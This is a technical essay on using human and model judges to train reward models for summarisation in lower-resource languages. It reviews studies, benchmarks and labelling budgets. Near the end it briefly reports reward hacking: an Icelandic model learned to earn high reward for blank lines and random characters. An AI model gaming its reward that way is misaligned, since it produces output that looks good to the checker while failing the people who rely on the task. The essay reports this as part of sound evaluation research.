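The held-back labels used to check a reward model have to come from people. If they come from the same judge that labeled the training data, a biased reward model can score higher than an accurate one. On clear-cut pairs, a perfect reward model would match only 65% of the labels from the judge with random errors, while a reward model that had learned a judge's bias toward longer summaries could match nearly all of that judge's labels.

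The developer can repeat the breakdown for fluency by asking the reader to mark separately which summary is in better Swahili and which is better overall. A judge that favors fluent writing will agree with the reader much less often on pairs where the reader preferred the clumsier summary. A judge that is insensitive to grammar will be close to 50% agreement on pairs where the summaries have the same content and differ only in language. Such pairs may be rare, but the developer can make them by adding grammatical errors to copies of good summaries. The right answer is then known in advance, although someone who knows Swahili well has to check that the errors are realistic.

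To test whether agreement depends on who wrote the summaries, the developer can use pairs that contain one human-written and one model-written summary. The developer compares how often the judge agrees with the reader when the reader chose the human's summary and when the reader chose the model's. The same comparison works for two different summarising models, but not if one summariser wrote every summary.

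As with length, 200 pairs can reveal only a strong bias. The categories also overlap, because human and machine summaries often differ in length. A logistic regression can partly separate their effects by predicting the judge's choice from the reader's choice, the differences in length and fluency, and the source. Even a judge with no length bias may show a small length effect in this regression if longer summaries tend to be better and the reader's labels contain mistakes.

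Another useful check is whether the judge's mistakes fall mostly on pairs where readers disagree. Those mistakes do less harm than the constant error rate in the derivation implies, since many readers would have accepted either summary. A breakdown of the mistakes that shows no pattern rules out only the patterns that were tested. A judge could be reliable on length and grammar and still misread regional vocabulary or the names of local institutions.

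### Label quality in English summarisation

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) trained reward models on comparisons with different levels of human agreement. They kept the English comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' release that had more than one rater, and made four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, pairs across a spread of agreement levels, and a random sample. They tested each reward model on 1,267 other comparisons.

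The reward model trained on the low-agreement set was the least accurate and improved most slowly, while the one trained on the set with a spread of agreement levels was the most accurate. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the rewards with expert ratings of English news summaries. The table gives the Kendall correlations for the most accurate version of each model.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
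|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Spread of levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Gooding and Mansoor conclude that a mixture of easy and hard comparisons works best. The spread set did best on coherence and relevance but far worse than the high-agreement and random sets on factual consistency, which matters most in a case like the hospital summary. Some of these differences may be due to chance. Gooding and Mansoor report that the random and spread sets contained similar levels of agreement, yet the reward model trained on the random set scored 0.69 on consistency and the one trained on the spread set scored 0.35.

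The low-agreement result shows that a reward model learns little from uninformative labels, but not how much damage a given rate of labelling error does. Gooding and Mansoor link agreement largely to how close two summaries are in quality. In one of their examples, 22 raters split evenly between two acceptable summaries, and in another all 22 chose the same one. When readers are split 50–50, $p$ is 0.5 and the label carries no information about which summary is better, however careful the rater. A judge with a high rate of random error would also produce uninformative labels.

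Close pairs are common in AI feedback. Gooding and Mansoor note that OpenAI's researchers agreed on only about 65% of comparisons between two varied outputs of one trained summariser. They agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, which were between a supervised model's summary and a human reference. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed on about 95%, so much of the original disagreement probably came from oversights rather than differences in taste. A developer who tests a judge on easy pairs will underestimate how often it errs on the pairs used in training.

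Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, tested label quality more directly. They collected 14,000 English documents, including news articles, medical papers and meeting transcripts, and had 13 models summarise them. Ten were large language models and three were older, smaller ones. Song and colleagues then had Llama 3 grade the summaries in four ways:

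- C1: the 8-billion-parameter version gave each summary one overall grade.
- C2: the 70-billion-parameter version did the same.
- C3: the larger version gave separate grades for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness.
- C4: the larger version checked each sentence for errors and each key fact for coverage, and the results became percentages.

The researchers built 92,000 preference pairs from each set of grades and trained a version of Llama 3 8B on each set of pairs with DPO, so these results involve no separate reward model. People then assessed 70 summaries from each version.

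| Feedback | Correlation with human scores | Rejected summaries that came from the older models | Faithfulness, human evaluation | Average of three criteria, human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.902 | 0.774 |
| C1 | 0.36 | 61% | 0.868 | 0.787 |
| C2 | 0.47 | 74% | 0.947 | 0.820 |
| C3 | 0.59 | 81% | 0.925 | 0.819 |
| C4 | 0.65 | 31% | 0.980 | 0.879 |

The weakest judge, the 8B model, made the summariser less faithful. Automated scoring on 1,400 documents showed a similar drop, from 0.864 to 0.836, so the result probably isn't due to the small human sample. Random errors would be expected to shrink the improvement in faithfulness, not reverse it, which suggests that the judge rewarded something that made the summaries less accurate.

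Better agreement with people didn't always produce a better summariser. From C2 to C3 the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.59, but the human evaluation stayed the same. From C3 to C4 the correlation rose by half as much, and the average rose from 0.819 to 0.879. Where the rejected summaries came from may explain this. Under C2 and C3, most pairs ranked a large model's summary above an older model's, so they mainly taught Llama 3 to write like a large language model, which it already did. C4 more often found faults in the large models' summaries.

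(Some of C4's advantage comes from the test. The human evaluation also counted faithful sentences and key facts, the same things that C4 had rewarded.)

Better labels helped more than extra ones. In the automated scoring, 13,000 pairs from C4 raised the average from 0.632 to 0.707, while 92,000 pairs from C2 or C3 raised it only to 0.662. But when Song and colleagues trained a reward model on C4 feedback and used it for reinforcement learning, the average fell to 0.619, below the score before training. They suggest that an 8B reward model had trouble combining scores on several criteria into one reliable number. They tried only one such setup, so the result may not apply to reward models in general.

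Song and colleagues left fluency out of the feedback because large models already write fluent English. A developer working in Yorùbá can't assume that a model's Yorùbá will be fluent.

### Reward models in 23 languages

Even if its labels are perfect, a reward model must also be able to read the language. In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) tested 23 models on translations of RewardBench, a collection of English response pairs. They translated the pairs into 23 languages with Google Translate, had people check the translations, and removed items that had several errors or depended on English. Each language has 2,869 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning, half of them reasoning tasks. A model's score is the percentage of pairs on which it prefers the right answer, averaged over categories, so guessing gives about 50.

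Compared with English, models that output a single number, like the reward models in this method, lost more than 8% on average and more than 13% at worst. Models prompted to choose an answer lost 3% on average and 6% at worst.

| Model | Type | Average | Lowest language | Highest language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Prompted judge | 83.5 | Persian, 81.9 | French, 85.2 |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 76.2 | Hebrew, 64.0 | Spanish, 79.8 |
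| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Reward model | 70.5 | Greek, 60.5 | Portuguese, 75.5 |
| Tülu 2.5 13B | Reward model | 66.9 | Hindi, 56.3 | Portuguese, 75.2 |

Accuracy varied widely between languages, which the averages don't show. The Tülu model scored 75% in Portuguese but did little better than guessing in Hindi. The losses also depended on the task. Across the ten best models, scores fell by 2.3 points on reasoning and 6.2 on chat, and the URM model lost 20.8 points on chat. Summarization is probably closer to chat, since neither usually has one correct answer.

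Some newer models do much better. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues report 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model, and 90.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a prompted judge, both higher than GPT-4 Turbo. The Skywork model was trained only on English preference data, but its base model was multilingual, so a reward model doesn't always need preference labels in a language to rank answers in that language. However, Magistral Small, which Mistral released in 2025, scored only 78.9%.

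The Skywork model still scores higher in some languages than in others. It averaged 90.7% in the six Western European languages that Zhang and colleagues list separately, which implies about 87.3% in the others. The corresponding figures for the Qwen judge are 91.3% and 90.6%. RewardBench has been public since 2024, so developers may have tuned newer models to tasks like those it contains, and the improvement on unfamiliar tasks could be smaller.

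These scores are not evidence about Swahili or Yorùbá. Nearly all the languages in the benchmark are in classes 3 to 5 of the scheme by Joshi and colleagues, and the least resourced are languages such as Hebrew, Greek, Indonesian and Ukrainian.

### What translated test items leave out

Translation lets researchers compare the same pairs across languages, but it removes much of what a developer would want to test. The label records which answer was better in English. Google Translate then produces both Hindi versions, so neither was composed in Hindi and both carry the patterns of machine translation. A clumsy English answer may not be clumsy in translation. A reward model can score 90% on such pairs and still be unable to tell natural Hindi from awkward Hindi, a distinction on which judges of non-English text have often been weakest.

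Filtering leaves even fewer questions about the language itself. Gureja and colleagues reasonably removed items about English rhymes and grammar but added no equivalent questions about Hindi or Greek. They had native speakers check the labels, and agreement in Hindi rose from 84.1% to 94.2% after refinement. But the researchers had discussed the disagreements with the speakers by then, so the higher figure isn't an independent check.

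Translation quality also affects the scores. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker open translator, models' scores fell by 1% to 3%, so part of the gap from English may come from the translations and not from the reward models. The benchmark's creators describe it as machine translation that people filtered, as does *mR3* (2025), which introduces a family of multilingual reward models. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) instead calls it professionally human-translated.

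One small section of the benchmark tests judgments of actual German and Chinese writing, using professional ratings of translations made by different systems. When the two translations differed widely in quality, the ten best models chose the better one in 82% to 95% of English-to-German pairs. When the translations were close in quality, the range fell to 55% to 69%. There were just 100 pairs of each kind, but German is one of the best-resourced languages in the world, so close pairs in Swahili are unlikely to be easier.

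### Tests built for several languages

*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) used less translation. Its 4,981 pairs in 18 languages include chat answers compared by people, mathematics solutions written in the language of the question, and answers into which a model had inserted foreign words. The mean of the 12 judges' and reward models' average accuracies is 66.7%, slightly below the 68.9% given in the paper's text. The best was an earlier Skywork reward model with 76.2%, ahead of GPT-4 with 74.6%.

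On questions about rhymes, homophones and alphabetical order, accuracy was 12.8% lower in low-resource languages than in English, and on safety it was 18.4% lower. Son and colleagues count a language as low-resource if it makes up no more than 0.1% of Common Crawl. On mathematics, accuracy was higher in low-resource languages, and they think this is because the model that wrote the solutions made more obvious mistakes in those languages. The same could happen with summaries, since a weak Swahili summariser produces some very bad ones, which can make a judge look better in Swahili than in English.

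On the benchmark's safety pairs, eight of the 12 models scored below 50%. One reward model, FsfairX, scored 14%, although it scored 74% to 88% on the other tasks. Random errors can't push accuracy that far below 50%, so the errors were systematic. These models consistently preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request to one that refused, even though the refusals were in better language. A model had written the refusals directly, while Google Translate had produced the harmful answers.

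Son and colleagues also tested whether scores stay the same across 122 languages. They used reading-comprehension exercises that people had translated, and made a bad version of each by mixing up passages, questions and answers. With $\Delta S_i$ for the gap between the average scores of good and bad exercises in language $i$, their consistency index over $N$ languages is

$$\text{LCI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta S_i}{\max_j \Delta S_j}$$

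A model scores 1 if the gap between its scores for good and bad exercises is the same in every language. The commercial judges scored about 0.8 or higher, while the open judges and reward models generally did not exceed 0.6. The gap was narrower in lower-resource languages because good exercises got lower scores and bad ones got higher scores.

Random errors would produce this pattern. If a judge swaps the scores for good and bad exercises with probability $e$, the average gap shrinks by the same factor of $1-2e$ as before, so an index of 0.6 would correspond to swapping 20% of the pairs in a typical language and none in the best. A judge that gave more cautious scores in unfamiliar languages would get the same index without ranking anything wrongly. One open judge, Prometheus 2, did reverse some scores outright. It gave a good exercise 5 out of 5 in English and 1 in Malayalam, where its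 stated reason was that the question had nothing to do with the passage, and it gave a scrambled exercise 1 in English and 5 in Amharic.

Zhou and colleagues found a different distortion on the M-RewardBench pairs, where their judges and reward models tended to score the same content higher in languages with less web text. The rank correlation was −0.81 for the reward models. Accuracy on pairs doesn't reveal this. On the safety items, one Skywork reward model chose correctly on 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian ones, but a single cutoff for all languages accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

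This bonus is harmless in preference training in one language because it cancels out of the reward gap. It becomes a problem if a developer uses the same cutoff to filter summaries from several languages. It could also reward a multilingual summariser for answering in the wrong language, a risk that Zhou and colleagues raised but didn't test.

Son and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict usefulness by having five reward models each pick the best of 32 solutions to competition mathematics problems in several languages. The models' scores on *MM-Eval* predicted their success well (an R-squared of 0.85), but their scores on M-RewardBench hardly did. This is weak evidence about summaries, because the test covered only five models and only mathematics, and neither benchmark's main tasks include summaries. A developer with 200 labelled Swahili pairs can measure the reward model directly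 by counting how often it gives the higher reward to the summary the reader chose, with the same breakdown by length, fluency and source. Those pairs have to stay out of the model's training data.

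## Ways to train when the judge is weak in the language

A judge that writes clumsy Norwegian can still help to train a model that writes good Norwegian. Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026) trained a chatbot this way in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*. A judge that can't recognise bad grammar can't train a model to improve its grammar, but their model already wrote fluent Norwegian, so the training only had to preserve that fluency.

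### Learning from the model's own answers

The starting point was NorMistral, an 11-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a large body of Norwegian text. Samuel and colleagues first trained it on 1,000 English conversations so that it would answer requests. It then wrote eight answers to each of a long series of Norwegian prompts, and a judge graded every answer from 1 to 10. The grades replaced the reward model. With $r_i$ for the grade of answer $i$, the training step calculates

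$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

and makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The usual penalty keeps the model close to where it started.

The study's guidelines list *stå opp for seg selv*, a word-for-word copy of "stand up for yourself", as unnatural Norwegian. If NorMistral never writes this phrase, the judge's grades cannot reinforce it. If one answer in eight contains it and the judge doesn't detect it, that answer is as likely to score above the average as below it, so training leaves the phrase about as common as before. Fine-tuning on translated answers is riskier because its loss is the negative log-probability of the translated text. This loss is largest for wording that the model would hardly ever choose, so an unnatural phrase in a translation strongly pushes the model towards using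 it.

This protects the model from a judge that overlooks poor language, but not from one that rewards it. If the judge preferred phrases that resemble English, answers containing them would score above average and the model would learn to use those phrases more often.

The main judge was Mistral Nemo 12B, an English-focused chat model built on the same base as NorMistral. Samuel and colleagues compared three models: NorMistral trained on its own answers, NorMistral fine-tuned on machine-translated answers to the same prompts, and Mistral Nemo. Five native speakers compared the fluency of the models' answers to 100 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, they preferred the model trained on its own answers to the one trained on translations 67.5% of the time, and to the judge 91.8% of the time. They preferred the model trained on translations to the judge 87.5% of the time. Most of the advantage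 over the judge therefore came from NorMistral's earlier training on Norwegian text, and training on its own answers instead of translations added a smaller improvement.

About a third of the comparisons between the two NorMistral models were ties, so 67.5% means roughly 51 wins, 33 ties and 16 losses. The margin of error, about 7 points, is small enough to support the conclusion.

The team then repeated the training with seven other judges. They measured fluency with a scoring model that matched the native speakers' majority choice on 85.5% of pairs with a clear winner. The writing score is the judge's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Norwegian rewriting and summarising tasks.

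| Judge | Judge's fluency | Judge's writing score | Fluency of the model it trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 67.0 | 29.7 | 92.2 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 83.4 | 70.4 | 94.2 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 70.9 | 20.2 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 50.0 | 92.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2 | 57.7 | 93.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 39.0 | 43.5 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 43.2 | 59.9 | 93.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.7 | 75.2 | 92.9 |

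The judge's own fluency had practically no effect on the fluency of the trained models (a correlation of 0.07). Samuel and colleagues also see no clear relation with the judge's other abilities, but the writing scores in the table do correlate with the trained models' fluency (0.77). With eight judges this could be luck, and the trained models differ by only about two points, so a developer can probably ignore this correlation.

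Translated text did more harm than a poor judge did. When the initial 1,000 examples were machine translations instead of English originals, the final fluency score fell from 94.2 to 91.0.

### What the Norwegian result leaves open for summaries

Samuel and colleagues told the native speakers to ignore factual accuracy, completeness and length, so in the hospital example the speakers would have preferred the smooth summary with the false claim. The study did test summarising, but the only evaluator was Llama 3.3 70B, so it gives no human evidence that a weak judge improves the content of summaries.

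The judge also saw a human-written English answer to each prompt, taken from the English dataset that supplied the prompts. It could therefore compare the Norwegian text with a good answer in its best language. A developer working on Swahili news would lack such answers, but could translate English news articles into Swahili and show the judge the English reference summaries. However, a summariser borrows phrasing from its source, so a translated article could bring back the unnatural language that the method is meant to keep out.

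The approach also needs a model that already writes the language well. Norwegian has one and Swahili may too, but a developer working in a language with very little text may have no fluent model to preserve.

In the Danish experiment by Zhang and colleagues, training a model on its own answers did little to improve its test scores. This is compatible with the Norwegian result, which concerned fluency, because a model can keep its fluency without learning anything useful from the judge.

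### Training a better judge

The developer can also try to improve the judge. In *M-Prometheus*, Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 to grade single answers and to choose between two. The training examples were in English, French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the non-English ones from scratch, including answers of deliberately varied quality. The table gives accuracy on two collections of answer pairs described earlier.

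| Model size | MM-Eval: before | MM-Eval: after | M-RewardBench: before | M-RewardBench: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 57.9% | 63.8% | 66.7% | 68.3% |
| 7B | 66.1% | 69.7% | 78.0% | 77.5% |
| 14B | 68.2% | 77.3% | 80.8% | 79.5% |

On MM-Eval, the 14B judge beat GPT-4o, which scored 71.9%. Its gains were mainly in safety, questions about language, and spotting answers that mix languages. The untrained models were better on chat, which is probably closer to summarising. None of the tests involved summaries.

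Training did make the judges more useful for selecting answers. When the 14B judge chose the best of 30 answers to each question in French, Chinese or Hindi, its choices beat the original answers 64.4% of the time, compared with 54.6% before training. Llama 3.3 70B decided the winners, though, so these figures don't show whether human raters would prefer the chosen answers.

Pombal and colleagues also varied the base model and the training data separately, and found that the base model mattered far more. With the same English judging data, accuracy on M-RewardBench ranged from 64.5% for a judge built on Mistral 7B to 78.2% for one built on Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding different kinds of multilingual data to the Qwen judge changed its accuracy by less than 1.5 points. Developers' emphasis on languages was a poor guide to which base model would do best, since Aya Expanse and EuroLLM, both designed for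 many languages, made worse judges than Qwen.

Training judges on translated data had mixed results. On MM-Eval, adding examples translated into three languages lowered the Qwen judge's accuracy from 64.6% to 62.8%, while adding examples written directly in those languages left it nearly unchanged at 64.8%. On M-RewardBench, whose test pairs are themselves translations, the translated examples did slightly better.

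### Knowing Basque or knowing how to judge

Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026), in *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, compared language knowledge and judging data more directly. They used two 8-billion-parameter models: Llama 3.1, which knows little Basque, and Latxa, a version of Llama 3.1 with further training on Basque. Both learned to grade answers from 1 to 5. These are the correlations with the correct grades on 500 Basque test items:

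| Judging data used in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Latxa 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.745 or 0.460 |
| Basque translations | 0.717 | – |
| English originals | – | 0.760 |
| English, Spanish and Basque | 0.732 | 0.805 |

The Basque model with English judging data outperformed the English-oriented model with Basque judging data by 0.043, which is not a large gap for a test of this size. The paper gives two figures for untrained Latxa, 0.745 and 0.460, so it is unclear how much the model's ability in Basque and the judging data each contributed. If 0.745 is right, ability in Basque raised the correlation by 0.36 and the English judging data added almost nothing. If 0.460 is right, ability in Basque raised it by 0.07 and the judging data by 0.30. The higher figure is more likely because it matches the paper's average for untrained models, but this doesn't rule out an error.

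GPT-4o wrote each test answer to deserve a certain grade, so the "correct" grades didn't come from people either. The training data came from the same kind of procedure. Zubiaga and colleagues therefore ran a second test on human-graded answers that they had machine-translated into Basque. All the correlations were much lower. Training on judging data raised the small Latxa's correlation from 0.213 to 0.308 but lowered the 70-billion-parameter version's from 0.424 to 0.336. GPT-5.2, with no special training, reached 0.606.

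The large Latxa also had no clear advantage over the ordinary Llama of the same size, which scored 0.417. Language-specific training seems to matter most when the model is small. A developer should therefore start by testing the strongest general model on human-labelled pairs, and train a judge only if that model fails or costs too much to run. Training a judge on data that resembles the test can produce high scores without making the judge agree more with people.

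### Using disagreement between languages

*When Languages Disagree* proposes a method that requires no training. The judge translates an item into several languages and assesses each version separately, giving a reason each time. If the verdicts conflict, it reads all of them with their reasons and assesses the item again, for up to three rounds. The process stops once agreement, the share of language pairs with the same verdict, exceeds 0.8. With four versions, a single differing verdict lowers agreement to 0.5, so the judge stops early only when all four match.

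This raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B on story completion from 74.5% to 78.8%, and that of GPT-4.1 on questions about cause and effect from 82.8% to 85.4%. A simple majority vote across languages was much less reliable, and lowered Qwen's accuracy on the cause-and-effect questions from 58.6% to 49.0%. The reasons given for the verdicts seem to matter, since asking the judge to reconsider in a single language produced part of the gain.

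These were questions with one right answer, and the judge saw one answer at a time. For summaries, the method could hide clumsy Swahili, just as translating before judging can. It also multiplies the number of judge calls. Fu and Lu, who developed the method, suggest using its improved verdicts to train a cheaper judge, but they didn't try this.

### Small sets of human preferences

If no judge is good enough, the developer can train on human choices alone. The studies that tried this with summaries had very few such choices.

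The correlation of 0.88 that Kahla and Yang reported for their Arabic reward model probably doesn't show how well the model would do on a new article. Each of the 97 articles had 18 scores. If the researchers shuffled the scores individually, as they seem to have done, the model was almost certainly trained on scores from every article in the test set. The chance that a given test score came from an article with no training scores is $0.2^{17}$, or about one in a trillion.

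A fair test would use about 78 whole articles for training and 19 for testing. The correlation might still be reasonably high, but the 0.88 does not show that it would be.

No human rater compared the final summaries, so they don't settle the question. Kahla and Yang relied on ROUGE instead. ROUGE-1 rose from 4.64 for the fine-tuned Llama 2 to 4.95 after reinforcement learning and 4.72 after DPO. These scores are suspiciously low. An older Arabic summariser that had scored 33.2 with another version of the ROUGE software scored 4.6 with this one, probably because this version's default settings discard everything except Latin letters and digits. If so, the scores mostly measure whether the summaries contain the same numbers as the references, and a rise of 0.3 doesn't show whether the Arabic improved.

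In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization*, Harðarson, Loftsson and Ólafsson (2025) trained two models to summarise rulings of Iceland's Supreme Court: GPT-SW3, a 1.3-billion-parameter model for the Nordic languages, and the mostly English Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters. They first trained both on about 2,000 rulings with summaries by lawyers, then applied preference training using pairs of generated summaries. They don't report how many pairs there were or who labelled them. An experienced attorney graded summaries of 25 rulings on a scale of 1 to 5.

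| Model | ROUGE-1 | Quality of Icelandic | Legal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SW3, supervised only | 0.283 | 4.04 | 2.68 |
| GPT-SW3 with reinforcement learning | 0.269 | 3.96 | 2.56 |
| GPT-SW3 with DPO | 0.338 | 3.24 | 1.96 |
| Llama 2, supervised only | 0.306 | 2.92 | 2.04 |
| Llama 2 with DPO | 0.314 | 2.88 | 2.52 |
| Summaries by lawyers | – | 4.96 | 4.80 |

Harðarson and colleagues conclude that preference training can improve legal accuracy, though not consistently. In the attorney's grades, it improved accuracy only for Llama 2. Both kinds of preference training lowered GPT-SW3's grades, DPO by a lot. The attorney thought the DPO version was the least accurate, but it had the highest ROUGE score of any model, so a developer relying on ROUGE would have picked it.

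None of the preference training improved the quality of the Icelandic. The small Nordic model wrote much better Icelandic than a Llama model five times its size. This fits the Norwegian result that fluency came from pretraining on text in the language, and that later training could mainly preserve or damage it.

In early attempts at reinforcement learning, the reward model also gave GPT-SW3 high rewards for writing blank lines, random characters and broken word endings. Rescaling the rewards stopped this, but GPT-SW3 then learned very slowly, which may be why its grades stayed so close to those of the supervised version.

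### Grammar checks instead of a judge

Some training signals need neither a judge's opinion nor new human preferences. SAGA, a 2026 method for Nordic languages, uses a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Model judges have often been weakest on grammar, so a separate tool for it is an attractive addition. But a parser doesn't check content, such as whether the whole hospital is closing. A summariser could also pass a grammar test by writing very short, simple sentences, so the developer would still need a signal for content.

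Another option is to make training pairs from existing text, as Samuel and colleagues did for the fluency scorer in their evaluation, which is otherwise an ordinary reward model. Some pairs matched a sentence from a learner's essay with its corrected version. For others, the researchers translated a good Norwegian sentence into English and back, then labelled the original as better. A Swahili developer could make pairs of the second kind from any collection of well-written Swahili, if translation software exists for the language.

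The scorer agreed with the native speakers 85.5% of the time, which compares well with individual annotators' 83.2% agreement with the consensus. However, many of those comparisons involved Mistral Nemo, whose Norwegian was plainly worse, and close pairs would be harder to judge. Samuel and colleagues used the scorer only to measure fluency. A summariser trained to raise the scorer's rating might learn to exploit its flaws, as GPT-SW3 did with the Icelandic reward model.

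### Dividing a labelling budget

Suppose the Swahili developer can afford 1,000 human comparisons. Each Norwegian annotator took 15 to 20 hours for 300 pairs, or three to four minutes per pair. Swahili annotators would also have to read the article, so five minutes per pair is a reasonable guess. The 1,000 comparisons would then take about 83 hours and cost about 20,000 kroner (roughly $2,000) at the Norwegian study's rate of 236 kroner an hour.

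Spending all the money on human training labels would be wasteful if the judge's errors are random. Under the noise formula from the previous section, a label with error rate $e$ carries about $(1-2e)^2$ as much information as a perfect one on nearly even pairs. A label is therefore worth 0.36 of a perfect label if it comes from a reader who errs on 20% of pairs, and 0.25 if it comes from a judge that errs on 25%. At those error rates, 1,000 human labels carry as much information as about 1,440 judge labels, which would cost less than $3 at the rate Mikhailov and colleagues paid. Even if the judge erred on 45% of pairs, 36,000 of its labels would carry the same information and cost about $60.

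That calculation fails completely if the judge has a systematic bias. The developer therefore has to find out what kind of errors the judge makes before deciding who should label the training data. One possible division is:

| Purpose | Human comparisons |
|---|---|
| Choose the prompt on 50 pairs | 50 |
| Test the judge on 200 other pairs | 200 |
| Add two more readers for 100 of the test pairs | 200 |
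| Compare the summariser before and after training | 200 |
| Keep in reserve until the test results are in | 350 |

The developer can first test the judge without readers, by running it on unlabelled pairs in both orders and dropping any model that often gives unusable answers or changes its verdict. The 200 test pairs then give an agreement figure to within about 7 points and reveal any large bias, and the extra readers are used to estimate the human ceiling. For the final comparison, readers choose between summaries from the old and new models. With 200 pairs, a win rate of 57% is enough to show a real improvement. The Arabic study did not include this comparison. In the Icelandic study, the comparison overturned the ROUGE ranking.

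The reserve should go where the test results point:

- **The judge's errors show no pattern.** The judge labels the training data, and the reserve enlarges the test to 550 pairs. This narrows the margin on overall agreement to 4 points. The margin on the difference between pairs where readers chose the longer and the shorter summary falls from 14 points to about 8.
- **The judge favours long summaries.** The developer trains only on pairs of similar length and spends the reserve on checking the judge on such pairs.
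- **The judge catches false claims but can't assess the Swahili.** The judge labels for accuracy, and training uses the summariser's own output, provided that it already writes well. Instead of making comparisons, readers correct the language of about 350 summaries, if a correction also takes five minutes. Each original and its correction form a pair with a nearly certain label, which can train or test a fluency scorer.
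- **The judge does little better than chance.** The developer tries other judges on the same labelled pairs, which costs almost nothing, and confirms any winner on new pairs from the reserve. If they all fail, the reserve and the 50 prompt-selection pairs provide 400 labels for direct training.

In the last case, 400 labels from readers who err on 20% of pairs carry about as much information as 144 error-free ones. Gooding and Mansoor used 2,000 pairs for each of their English reward models, and some of those models still judged factual consistency poorly. The developer might do better to pay the readers to write or correct summaries for supervised training.

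These proportions are a judgment that no study has tested. A developer with only 300 comparisons would have to drop the extra readers and shrink the final comparison, but should still test the judge before training on its labels. However many comparisons there are, all summaries of the same article must stay in the same set, so that a reward model can't score well just by memorizing articles.
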